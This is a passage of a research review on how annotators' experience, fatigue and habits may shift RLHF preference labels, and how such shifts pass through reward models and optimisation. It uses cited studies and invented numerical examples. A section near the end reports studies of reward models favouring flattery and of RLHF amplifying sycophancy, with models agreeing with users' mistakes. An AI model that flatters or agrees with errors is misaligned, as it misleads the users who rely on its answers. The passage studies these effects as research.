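Annotators also do far more repetitive work than panel members. The weekly questionnaires in the German experiment took less than three hours in total over four months, and an annotator can spend longer than that on comparisons in a single day. Since Burgard and colleagues found larger differences after shorter gaps, annotators' more concentrated work may have stronger effects. Panel organisers don't grade members' opinions, whereas some labelling clients check annotators' choices against an answer key. The survey evidence gives some reason to think that asking people for their opinion again does little to change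 it, but it doesn't cover people who learn which opinions a client will accept.

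## How experience changes comparisons of AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some annotators more labelling experience than others and then measured which of two AI outputs they preferred. The nearest experiments gave people a few minutes of earlier work, or feedback on it, and measured something else, such as the words they used to describe a picture. The rest of the evidence comes from work records and comparisons between different kinds of people, which make it hard to show that experience caused a difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that changes in an annotator's state during a session distort preference labels.

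Experience could change an annotator's choices in at least four ways. It could shift the standard they judge by, teach them rules and shortcuts, help them recognise machine-written style, or make them like that style more or tire of it as it becomes familiar. Researchers have studied each of these with a different kind of task, so the size of an effect in one study is weak evidence of its size in preference labels.

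### A moving standard

People often judge an item against the ones they have just seen. An annotator may rate an average answer higher after reading ten weak answers than after reading ten excellent ones. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, describe an annotator who suspected this effect while scoring texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they might have started to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have.

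*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment in which Scholer and colleagues created this kind of contrast. People judged how relevant documents were to a search. Those who began with twenty high-quality documents rated the next 28 documents about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who began with twenty poor ones.

Thomas and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own data, more than 300,000 labels that almost 600 trained judges gave to results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When a judge's first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". When the first label was "bad", they were 14% less likely to be "perfect". The first label's influence disappeared after about ten more labels. The team suggests that judges start from their first score and adjust it for differences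 they notice, so they stay close to it when differences in quality are hard to see. If that is right, a developer could not easily predict whether a run of good outputs would raise or lower the next rating.

An experiment on labelling tweets shows that earlier labelling can shift later labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Prolific members to different versions of the task. One group marked up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then marked the same tweets for offensive language. Another group did the two rounds in the opposite order. Annotators marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when they judged offensiveness first, but 54.4% when they had already judged the tweets for hate speech. They marked 33.5% of tweets as hate speech when they judged hate speech first and 31.8% when they judged it second.

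Random assignment rules out a selection effect here, but several exposure effects remain possible. Rude tweets may seem mild to annotators who have just been looking for hatred. The annotators had also read every tweet before, and they may have been tired, which is how Kern and colleagues explain a related result. Whatever the cause, models the team trained on labels from the different versions disagreed about some new tweets.

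Newell and Ruths (2016), in *How One Microtask Affects Another*, report a much larger shift. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to write five descriptive labels for each of ten pictures. The first five pictures showed food for one group, and scenes such as dance, sport and music for the other. The last five, which showed meals from around the world, were the same for everyone. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess a worker's group from the words they had used for the last five pictures. The better the classifier did, the more the two groups' answers must have differed:

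θ ≥ 2η − 1

Here η is the classifier's accuracy, and θ is the total variation distance, the share of one group's distribution of answers that does not overlap with the other's. A classifier that does no better than a coin toss (η = 0.5) gives a lower bound of 0. The bound in this experiment was 51%, because the classifier was right about three times in four. In a second experiment with different pictures, the bound was 31%. The effect shrank with each new picture after the change, from 28% on the first to 12% on the fifth.

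For a choice between two outputs, θ is the difference between the shares of each group that choose output A. A θ of 28% would mean a swing from 50% to 78%, for example. One should not expect a swing that large in preference labels, because people who write freely can differ in thousands of ways that would not change a choice. In both experiments, for instance, workers who had just described food used the word "food" less often and named more kinds of food. They had become more specific, but their tastes had not necessarily changed.

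Shifts in annotators' standards also matter less when they choose between two outputs side by side than when they rate outputs one at a time, say how strongly they prefer one, or decide whether an output is unsafe. All the effects above arose within a session, and randomising the order of items keeps them from favouring particular outputs. Randomisation would not help with a slower change, such as annotators becoming harder to impress over months of reading improving outputs. None of these studies measured such a change.

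### Rules and shortcuts

Annotators could apply one client's rules to another client's project, much as experienced workers in Woike's study gave memorised answers to a changed puzzle. No study seems to have measured how often this happens in labelling.

Annotators have opportunities to mix up instructions. Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300 million small tasks on Microsoft's labelling platform and found that only 28% of judges kept to one kind of task in a day. With each additional kind, accuracy on items with known answers fell by 0.3%. Judges may have confused the sets of instructions, but it may also be that inattentive judges switch more often, or that judges move on when a task goes badly. The team does not claim that switching caused the errors.

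Annotators may also learn which answers pass a client's checks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. In an earlier project, researchers judged about 100 example comparisons and gave them to annotators.

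The best experiment on how workers respond to accuracy thresholds suggests that they adapt less than one might expect. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) randomly varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to be accepted, and whether they could see how they were doing. The experiment covered 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers and 676,628 annotations. Workers did not become more accurate under a strict threshold or careless under a lenient one. Weaker workers under the strict threshold tended to leave, so the threshold changed the labels through a selection effect, by changing who gave them.

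This result may not carry over to preference labels, because it concerns accuracy, which workers can't easily raise at will. An annotator who notices that a client usually favours longer answers can satisfy the client by choosing them, which takes less effort than reading both answers carefully.

Other shortcuts save time. As a session went on, Bing's judges spent less time on each label and varied their scores less. Their scores also rose by about 1.1 points per hour on a 100-point scale. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges assumed a page was adequate instead of checking it. Over a longer period, workers who described pictures for Hata and colleagues repeated themselves slightly more. The share of unique word pairs fell from 82.4% at the start of their time on the task to 78.4% at the end.

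Shortcuts taken by crowd workers can affect models trained on their work. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 workers to write difficult questions about short passages, and recorded signs of low effort such as copying from the passage or reusing the same phrasing. Questions from workers who took more shortcuts were easier for a model to answer without reading everything, and models trained on those questions did worse on other people's questions. The study compared workers with one another, over at most a few dozen questions each, so it does not show that people take more shortcuts as they gain experience.

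A shortcut is also harder to spot in a preference label than in a written question. If the longer answer is better in most pairs, an annotator who always picks it will pass most checks, and their errors will all be in the pairs where the longer answer is worse.

### Recognising machine style

AI models' outputs have recurring stylistic patterns, such as repeated phrases and clichés. Someone who reads these outputs all day may notice the patterns sooner than an ordinary user and may start to give lower ratings to outputs that contain them.

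People can quickly learn to recognise machine writing if someone tells them whether their guesses are right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each pair with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o. They told a randomly chosen group the right answer after every pair. This group identified the human text 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without feedback, and only the group with feedback improved during the experiment. Participants who reported using AI often did no better than others, so exposure without feedback may teach little.

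The experiment also comes close to testing preference, because participants first had to say which text in each pair was easier to read. Both groups chose the AI text about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The feedback group had learned something about how machines write, but this apparently did not lead them to find AI text harder to read. This is weak evidence about annotators, since 17 pairs is very little practice and the text that is easier to read isn't always better.

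Readers with years of training reacted against machine style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had professional writers and AI models write passages in the style of well-known authors. The judges, 28 people from leading postgraduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, compared passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. The reported odds ratios imply that the trained readers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%.

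The trained readers disliked passages most when detection software confidently identified them as AI writing, and clichés explained part of this dislike. The general readers showed no such dislike. When the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the software rarely identified its passages as AI writing. The trained readers then preferred the AI passage 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%.

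This study compares two kinds of reader, so it cannot show how exposure to AI text changes an individual reader. The readers from writing programmes may have disliked clichés before they enrolled, and their courses taught them much more than how to recognise AI text. They had also written the human passages in the study, although nobody judged their own. The results do show that readers who notice and dislike machine style can reverse the outcome of a comparison.

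In both studies, a person had written one of the two texts. But preference annotators usually compare two outputs from the same model, so both may share the same patterns. Recognising those patterns would shift a label mainly when one output has more of them than the other.

### Familiarity and boredom

People tend to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, but repetition can also make them tired of it. An annotator who often sees answers that open with a cheerful summary could come to expect that opening or to hate it, and it isn't obvious which is more likely.

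Thomas and colleagues found that judges at Bing scored a page half a point higher, out of 100, for each time they had already seen its website. A page from a site seen for the fifth time therefore scored about two points more than one from a new site, which is meaningful because versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. But the sites that judges see most often are the ones that the search engine returns most often, and these are probably better than average. The team does not mention adjusting for site quality, so familiarity may account for only part of the increase.

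*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) offers a little evidence that annoyance grows with repeated exposure. The paper examines the spread of antithesis, such as sentences built around "rather than", in research papers on language technology. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. That annotator's rate did not climb within either batch, though it should have if each new example added to the irritation. Only one person's rate rose, and a change of mood between the two days would explain that equally well.

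A recent experiment on repeated exposure to AI-generated material also leaves the question open. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them deepfakes (fake or altered recordings of people), asked which were real, and told them after each answer whether they were right. Everyone then judged the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, and from 59.5% to 68.2% with a second set of videos, mainly because people mistook fewer fakes for real recordings.

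People accepted fewer of the videos as real the second time, whereas they should have accepted more if familiarity had made the videos more believable. However, they had already been told the right answers, which could easily have outweighed any effect of familiarity, and no group saw the videos twice without feedback. Hashmi and colleagues also did not ask whether people liked the videos or were bored by them. It remains unknown whether annotators come to like or dislike a model's style through repetition.

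### Inconsistent ratings are not proof of an exposure effect

Annotators often contradict themselves, but this does not by itself show that labelling has changed them. The most detailed figures come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who analysed the chatbot ratings in PRISM and also PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. Some prompts were reworded versions of others. In 281 cases where one person had rated both versions, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

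These differences have explanations other than experience. PRISM categorizes the 44 cases in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. It attributes 25 to content, such as greetings, that gives people little reason for a preference. Another 14 involved answers that a person could reasonably see in two ways. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that could seem either balanced or evasive because it stayed neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model.

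People may not recognise their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators gave preferences and did not notice when researchers swapped them.

The difference between inconsistency and an exposure effect is easiest to see in how one would calculate them. If y₁ is a person's first rating of an item and y₂ is the second, then

inconsistency = average of |y₂ − y₁|

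shift = average of (y₂ − y₁)

Suppose one annotator's rating of an answer goes from 40 to 70 and another's goes from 70 to 40. The average inconsistency is 30 points, but the average shift is zero. An exposure effect would appear as a shift that grows or persists as people gain experience. The figures from Ghafouri and colleagues measure the size of the differences and do not compare ratings from early and late in an annotator's work.

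In the study of annoying phrases, the annotators unknowingly judged 80 examples twice. One annotator changed 19 of the 80 labels, but only seven changes involved the "annoying" label. Three went towards it and four went away from it, so the annotator was inconsistent but showed almost no shift in how often they chose "annoying". In the first set of deepfake videos, by contrast, people reversed 28% of their answers, with 726 changes from "real" to "fake" and 486 the other way. Feedback may have caused this shift towards "fake".

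Removing inconsistent annotators changes the average rating. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters annotators this way to get cleaner data could end up with a stricter model.

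The rating scale could account for part of this link. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even if they barely read the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether the filter improves a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics did little to explain who was inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

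### When experience improves a label

Practice can also teach people to notice more and ignore distractions. Records from long labelling projects show little sign that practice makes most workers worse.

Hata and colleagues tracked Mechanical Turk workers through three projects in which people described pictures, wrote questions about them, or voted on whether other workers' questions and answers were correct. The busiest 1% of the picture describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Among people who completed at least 100 of these tasks, average accuracy hardly changed.

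| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Voting on questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers became faster without becoming less accurate. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the project with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Large drops in accuracy are also rare within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 people who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, and found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second.

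These results are about steadiness. There is less evidence that practice makes people more accurate. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) found that workers who returned for more of their text classification tasks were faster but no more accurate. Hardly anything else they varied affected accuracy either, so their task may have been a poor test of whether practice improves it. In *Chain Reactions*, a set of studies of short writing tasks, people found complex tasks less demanding after working on the same content, which could leave them more attention for judging.

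Experience may also make judges less susceptible to superficial influences such as a page's position. Thomas and colleagues asked 1,000 untrained judges to compare two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a glaring green background. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges in another project, being on the left raised a page's chances by only about 2%. The two groups saw different material, so experience may not explain the difference. If it does, experienced annotators would be better at the kind of comparison that produces preference labels.

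Annotators can agree with one another because they are skilled or because they use the same shortcut. Two doctors who both spot the same error in a medical answer will choose the same output, but two annotators who always choose the longer answer will also agree every time, whether or not they have read it. Supporters of experienced annotators often point out that these annotators agree with one another more, but a developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether the cause is skill or a shortcut.

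Agreement between annotators can rise even when nobody has learned anything. Four months after the original work, Gailit and colleagues asked two of their annotators to score 250 texts again. The correlation between their scores rose from a very low level to 0.68. But the team had picked 220 of those texts because the original scores differed so much, and some of that disagreement must have been chance, which would not recur. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators' original scores had a correlation of 0.63, so the second round looks more like a return to normal than an improvement.

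Greater agreement can also come with less accurate labels. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), workers rated the emotion in short clips of people talking about their lives. Some workers heard a speaker's clips in their original order, and others heard clips from different speakers in random order. Those who heard them in the original order agreed less with one another, but their average ratings were closer to what the speakers had said about their own feelings. The context helped the workers, although they did not all use it in the same way.

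The researchers could tell which ratings were better because they had asked the speakers. As a similar outside check, Hata and colleagues compared their own verdicts with a sample of the workers' majority verdicts and found a 98.2% match. For matters of taste, the only comparable check is to ask the product's intended users.

The meaning of the results on literary style depends on who those people are. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers when they judged the easily recognised AI passages. If both options were equally popular, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%.

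A literary publisher would have good reason to use the trained readers' labels, but a company that makes a story-writing app for the public would be wrong to prefer them just because they are more consistent. The general readers agreed little with one another partly because their tastes vary, and on average they leaned towards the AI passages that the trained readers rejected. The company would need labels from many general readers to measure that preference well, since a small team of experts would give it a precise measure of expert taste instead.

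Some developers want both new and experienced annotators to choose as the developers would, rather than by their own taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this approach "extension" because annotators apply the developers' judgement to more examples than the developers could label themselves. OpenAI's 75% rule fits this approach. The training has worked if an annotator gradually learns to make the researchers' choices, even while privately preferring the other output.

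Using experienced annotators is hardest to justify when the labels should represent first-time users, because annotators can't repeat their first reaction to a chatbot's style. The developer has to keep recruiting newcomers and accept some errors that practice would have prevented. Task design can reduce the effect of some of these errors. For example, showing each pair in both left-right orders balances out a preference for the left side.

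## How a shift in labels enters the reward model

A reward model has no record of who gave each label, so any effect of experience on annotators' choices is included in its scores as if it were a property of the outputs. The size of that effect in real labels is unknown, but the Bradley–Terry formula can be used to calculate how much an effect of a given size would change the scores.

### Adding exposure to the formula

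Adding the annotator's experience to the basic formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β·e·d)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards as a newcomer would judge them, and e is the annotator's exposure, for example 0 for a newcomer and 1 for an experienced annotator. The difference d is how much more A has than B of some feature, such as polish, length or comments in a program. β is the shift per unit of exposure and per unit of the feature, and it is positive if experience makes people like the feature more. When both outputs have the same amount of the feature, d is 0 and experience has no effect.

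A standard reward model has no variable for exposure, e, so the reward gap it learns is roughly r_A − r_B + β·ē·d, where ē is the average exposure across all the labels. A worker who gives a thousand labels counts a thousand times in that average.

A developer cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the learned gap comes from each part. A gap of 0.34 could mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that newcomers prefer it more strongly and experienced annotators do not. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, however large the sample is. A developer who recorded exposure with each label could at least try to estimate β separately.

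*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when something that affects people's choices is missing from the data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. That average covers annotators as well as outputs, so an output that experienced annotators dislike will fall in the ranking when they do more of the labelling, even if nobody's taste has changed.

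### An invented example

Suppose newcomers choose the more polished of two answers 60% of the time and experienced annotators choose it 45% of the time. All numbers in this example are invented. The formula gives a reward gap of 0.41 for newcomers, and experience lowers it by 0.61.

Now suppose 11% of the annotators are experienced. If everyone gives the same number of labels, the polished answer wins 0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 45% = 58.4% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.34. If the experienced 11% instead give 65% of the labels, the polished answer wins 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 45% = 50.3% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.01.

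| Share of labels from experienced annotators | Polished answer chosen | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 11% | 58.4% | 0.34 |
| 41% | 53.9% | 0.15 |
| 65% | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 80% | 48.0% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 45.0% | −0.20 |

In the 65% row, the reward model scores polished and plainer answers almost equally, although 89% of the annotators belong to the group that prefers polish. Beyond two-thirds, it scores the plainer answer higher. The 41% row uses the share of tasks that the busiest tenth of Mechanical Turk workers did in one set of academic records. For a product aimed at experts, the last row could be the right one.

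### Errors that cancel and shifts that do not

Suppose instead that experience made annotators less alike without moving them in a common direction. Half shift by 0.6 towards the polished answer and half by 0.6 away from it. Starting from the newcomers' 60%, the first half now choose it 73% of the time and the second half 45%. Together they choose it 59.2% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.37 instead of 0.41. The shifts don't cancel completely because the logistic function is curved, so equal shifts in opposite directions change the probability by different amounts.

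Collecting more labels does not remove a shift that annotators share. If experienced annotators give 65% of the labels, a developer who buys 1,000 independent labels will usually get a result within about 3 percentage points of 50.3%. With 100,000 labels, the result will usually be within 0.3 points of 50.3%, which is still about 10 points below the newcomers' 60%.

Real errors may well be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets, though they did not trace it to experience.

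### Fewer independent judgements than labels

Heavy reliance on a few people also makes the result less precise, even if experience has not changed them at all. Two labels from the same person tend to be more alike than two labels from different people, so the second adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one annotator's labels are. Every label counts in full if ρ is 0, while every label after an annotator's first is redundant if ρ is 1.

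Suppose 40 annotators give 250 labels each, for a total of 10,000, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45, so the labels are equivalent to about 10,000 / 13.45 = 743 independent ones. For an evenly split choice, the margin of error rises from 1 percentage point to 3.6. More labels from the same 40 people would hardly help, since they can never provide the equivalent of more than 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent labels. A thousand annotators giving ten labels each would provide the equivalent of about 6,900 independent labels.

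The limit is even clearer for one person. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of labels from a single correlated group that would match n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

If ρ is 0.05 for an annotator's labels, 19 of them match 10 independent labels, and 361 match 19 independent labels. No number of labels from that person can match 20 independent ones.

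In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark. Three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. A conventional analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample of the people they might have asked, none of the differences was significant. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two of three cases. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that three raters would not be enough however many sentences they rated.

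The raters scored outputs one at a time, and part of the variation came from one rater giving higher scores to everything. That part would disappear if they chose between two outputs instead. But the raters also disagreed about which models were better, and one gave clearly higher scores to longer strings of emojis while another did not. Such differences in taste would also affect choices between two outputs.

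Lost precision and a shared shift are separate problems. Forty annotators can give an imprecise result that doesn't lean either way, and a thousand annotators who each give one label can all share a shift. Hiring more annotators improves precision, but it reduces the shift only if the new annotators don't share it.

### A hypothesis about stressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar arithmetic to stress. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured the effect. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare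 outputs.

In their model, a fraction f of the labels comes from people in the altered state, which changes the probability of choosing a given output by δ. The overall probability is then

p = p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the probability without the altered state. If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts those by 15 percentage points, the total moves by 3 points. For two outputs that were evenly matched, the reward gap goes from 0 to 0.12.

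The model also covers annotators whose judgements are correlated because they share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgements are about as informative as 48 independent ones. The average shift is still 3 points. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

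Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their cumulative exposure to content.
- The trained model's comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of annotators differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models validate a distressed user's feelings much more than they redirect the user towards advice or help.
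- When a prompt could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction is about the annotators, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four are about finished models, whose warmth could have other causes. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that a company may have decided its chatbot should comfort people in distress.

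The proposed audit examines only the models' responses. An auditor gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five responses to each prompt. Software measures features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how often it hedges. The proposed pilot compares three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so the pilot can test whether the measurements work but cannot show how stress affects people.

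Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that an auditor with access to the labels look for choices that drift with time on task, and for annotators who all shift at once after an event such as a change of instructions. Choices that stay stable after the auditor accounts for the topic, the model version and the instructions would count against the hypothesis. The same checks would also help find exposure effects unrelated to stress. However, the necessary history, including what annotators have seen before and how long they have worked, is "usually unavailable" in RLHF datasets.

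### How optimisation can enlarge a small shift

A small reward gap can have a large effect on the finished model, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher. Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. For a simple choice between two kinds of answer, each with a fixed reward, the ideal result of this training is

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / λ)

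where Δr is the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty.

In the invented example, the starting model writes polished answers half the time and λ is 0.1. When experienced annotators give 11% of the labels, the trained model writes polished answers about 97% of the time. When they give 65%, it does so about 52% of the time. Optimisation has turned a difference of 8 percentage points in the labels into one of 44 points in the outputs. It enlarges legitimate preferences in the same way. Labels from newcomers alone, 60% of which favour polish, would produce a model that writes polished answers 98% of the time.

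The enlargement depends on the penalty and the starting model. With a λ of 1, the first model would write polished answers 58.4% of the time, exactly matching the labels, and a stronger penalty would keep it closer to an even split. A model that already wrote polished answers 99% of the time could hardly write more of them, so the two sets of labels would lead to results less than one percentage point apart. A model that began with 1% polished answers could increase much more, reaching about 23% with a λ of 0.1 and the larger reward gap.

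Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of reasoning on a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes. They added a user's wrong belief, such as a suggested answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average.

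An ordinary model then generated several responses to each question, and the one with the highest score was kept. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it where the reward favoured correction. So optimisation does not always make a model worse, and the sign of the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses largely predicts the direction of the change. That sign can be hard to guess from the labels, because annotators may favour agreement in most pairs while the reward favours correction on average, if a few agreeing responses lose by very large margins.

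Even a few labels can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons after removing all those that contained lists. It scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise identical. When they added comparisons that favoured lists, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Language models trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text, but so did one trained with the reward model from the cleaned data.

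This experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but it exaggerates the impact of a typical exposure effect. The cleaned data contained no comparisons in which a list lost, so nothing counterbalanced the new comparisons, which all favoured the list. In real data, experienced annotators would shift some of their choices on a feature that also appears in many other comparisons.

Reward models trained on ordinary data can also exaggerate a pattern. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. In a sample of the training data, when only one response contained jargon, it had won only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models'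 choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. The reward models favored lists and flattery only about as much as people did, though.

For four of the five features in that comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues hired experienced Prolific workers as judges. These workers had passed the platform's test for AI tasks and had approval rates of at least 99%. If practice makes people less tolerant of padding and jargon, the judges' experience could explain part of the difference between their preferences and the reward models'. The study had no newcomers to compare them with.

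Correcting one feature can move the problem elsewhere. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, which did not happen without the penalty. A developer who subtracts points for length because annotators have come to favour long answers could get a similar result. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot show whether such a correction has removed a bias or moved it. They recommend checking what the model writes after training and tracking several features at once.

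### Why quality checks miss a shared shift

Developers often check labels by measuring how well annotators agree. This catches people who choose at random, but it can favour people whose preferences have shifted in the same direction. Suppose experience had a stronger effect than in the earlier example, and experienced annotators chose the plainer answer 90% of the time while newcomers still chose the polished one 60% of the time. If experienced annotators gave 65% of the labels, one of their labels would match another randomly chosen label 68% of the time. A newcomer's label would match only about 46% of the time, so a developer who dropped the annotators with the lowest agreement would drop the newcomers.

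Filters based on annotator agreement are common. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Nvidia's team collected up to five annotations per response, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators whose agreement with others was consistently low. The team used a similar filter for the successor dataset, where the remaining labels reached an agreement (weighted kappa) of 0.89. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that annotators from one vendor tended to express stronger preferences than those from the other. They suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to do so, deliberately or not, though the prompts also differed.

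A related drawback of majority voting is that it exaggerates the more common preference. If 60% of annotators prefer one output, a vote among five of them will choose it about 68% of the time. A developer who keeps only the majority label turns a reward gap of 0.41 into one of 0.77, whether the preference comes from good judgement or from a shared habit.

Some developers don't filter annotators by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts OpenAI, which selected annotators who agreed with its researchers, with Anthropic, which in its early work let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Anthropic banned a few people, but for very poor work rather than disagreement. The paper argues that agreement is a poor test when labels are supposed to represent a population's preferences.

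Gold questions, which are comparisons with an answer key, have the same weakness if experienced staff write the key. In the original invented example, such staff would tend to mark the plainer answer as correct. Experienced annotators would pass 55% of these questions and newcomers 40%, although the newcomers are right about what newcomers prefer. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a check of this kind, in which a more expert and better-trained team labelled 210 items and the regular annotators matched those labels 91% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the annotators understood the guidelines, but the check could not reveal a habit that both teams had acquired from the same kind of work.

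Asking more reviewers may only add false confidence. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) analyse systems that ask one reviewer after another whether a label is correct. Suppose the system starts with even odds and assumes that each reviewer is independent and right 80% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds by four, so five in a row raise them to 1,024 to 1. But if all the reviewers approve the longer answer whether or not it is better, their approvals carry no information and the odds should still be even. Yang and colleagues propose a method that considers both a correct label and a shared bias as explanations for the agreement, and can ask for a new label or a final ruling instead of another review. This would help with a shift caused by experience only if the person giving the new label or ruling did not share that shift.

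Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts labels they kept out of training. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this test cannot detect a bias if the same group of annotators supplied the held-out labels. Suppose that experienced annotators give 80% of the labels in the original example. A reward model that scores the plainer answer higher will match 52% of the held-out labels, and one that scores the polished answer higher will match 48%, so the developer will keep the first. On labels from newcomers, the first would match 40% and the second 60%.

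## Screening for naive workers

Developers who want labels from naive workers to train or test a reward model can screen for them in several ways, all of which let some experienced people through. The simplest is to ask people what they have done before. Screens that use platform records are stronger, and the strongest method is to recruit outside the usual platforms.

### Asking workers about their experience

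A client can ask "Have you compared AI answers before?" and turn away everyone who says yes. This removes people who remember the work and are willing to admit it. People who remember a task may also be better at it than people who have forgotten it, as the records of the Cognitive Reflection Test showed.

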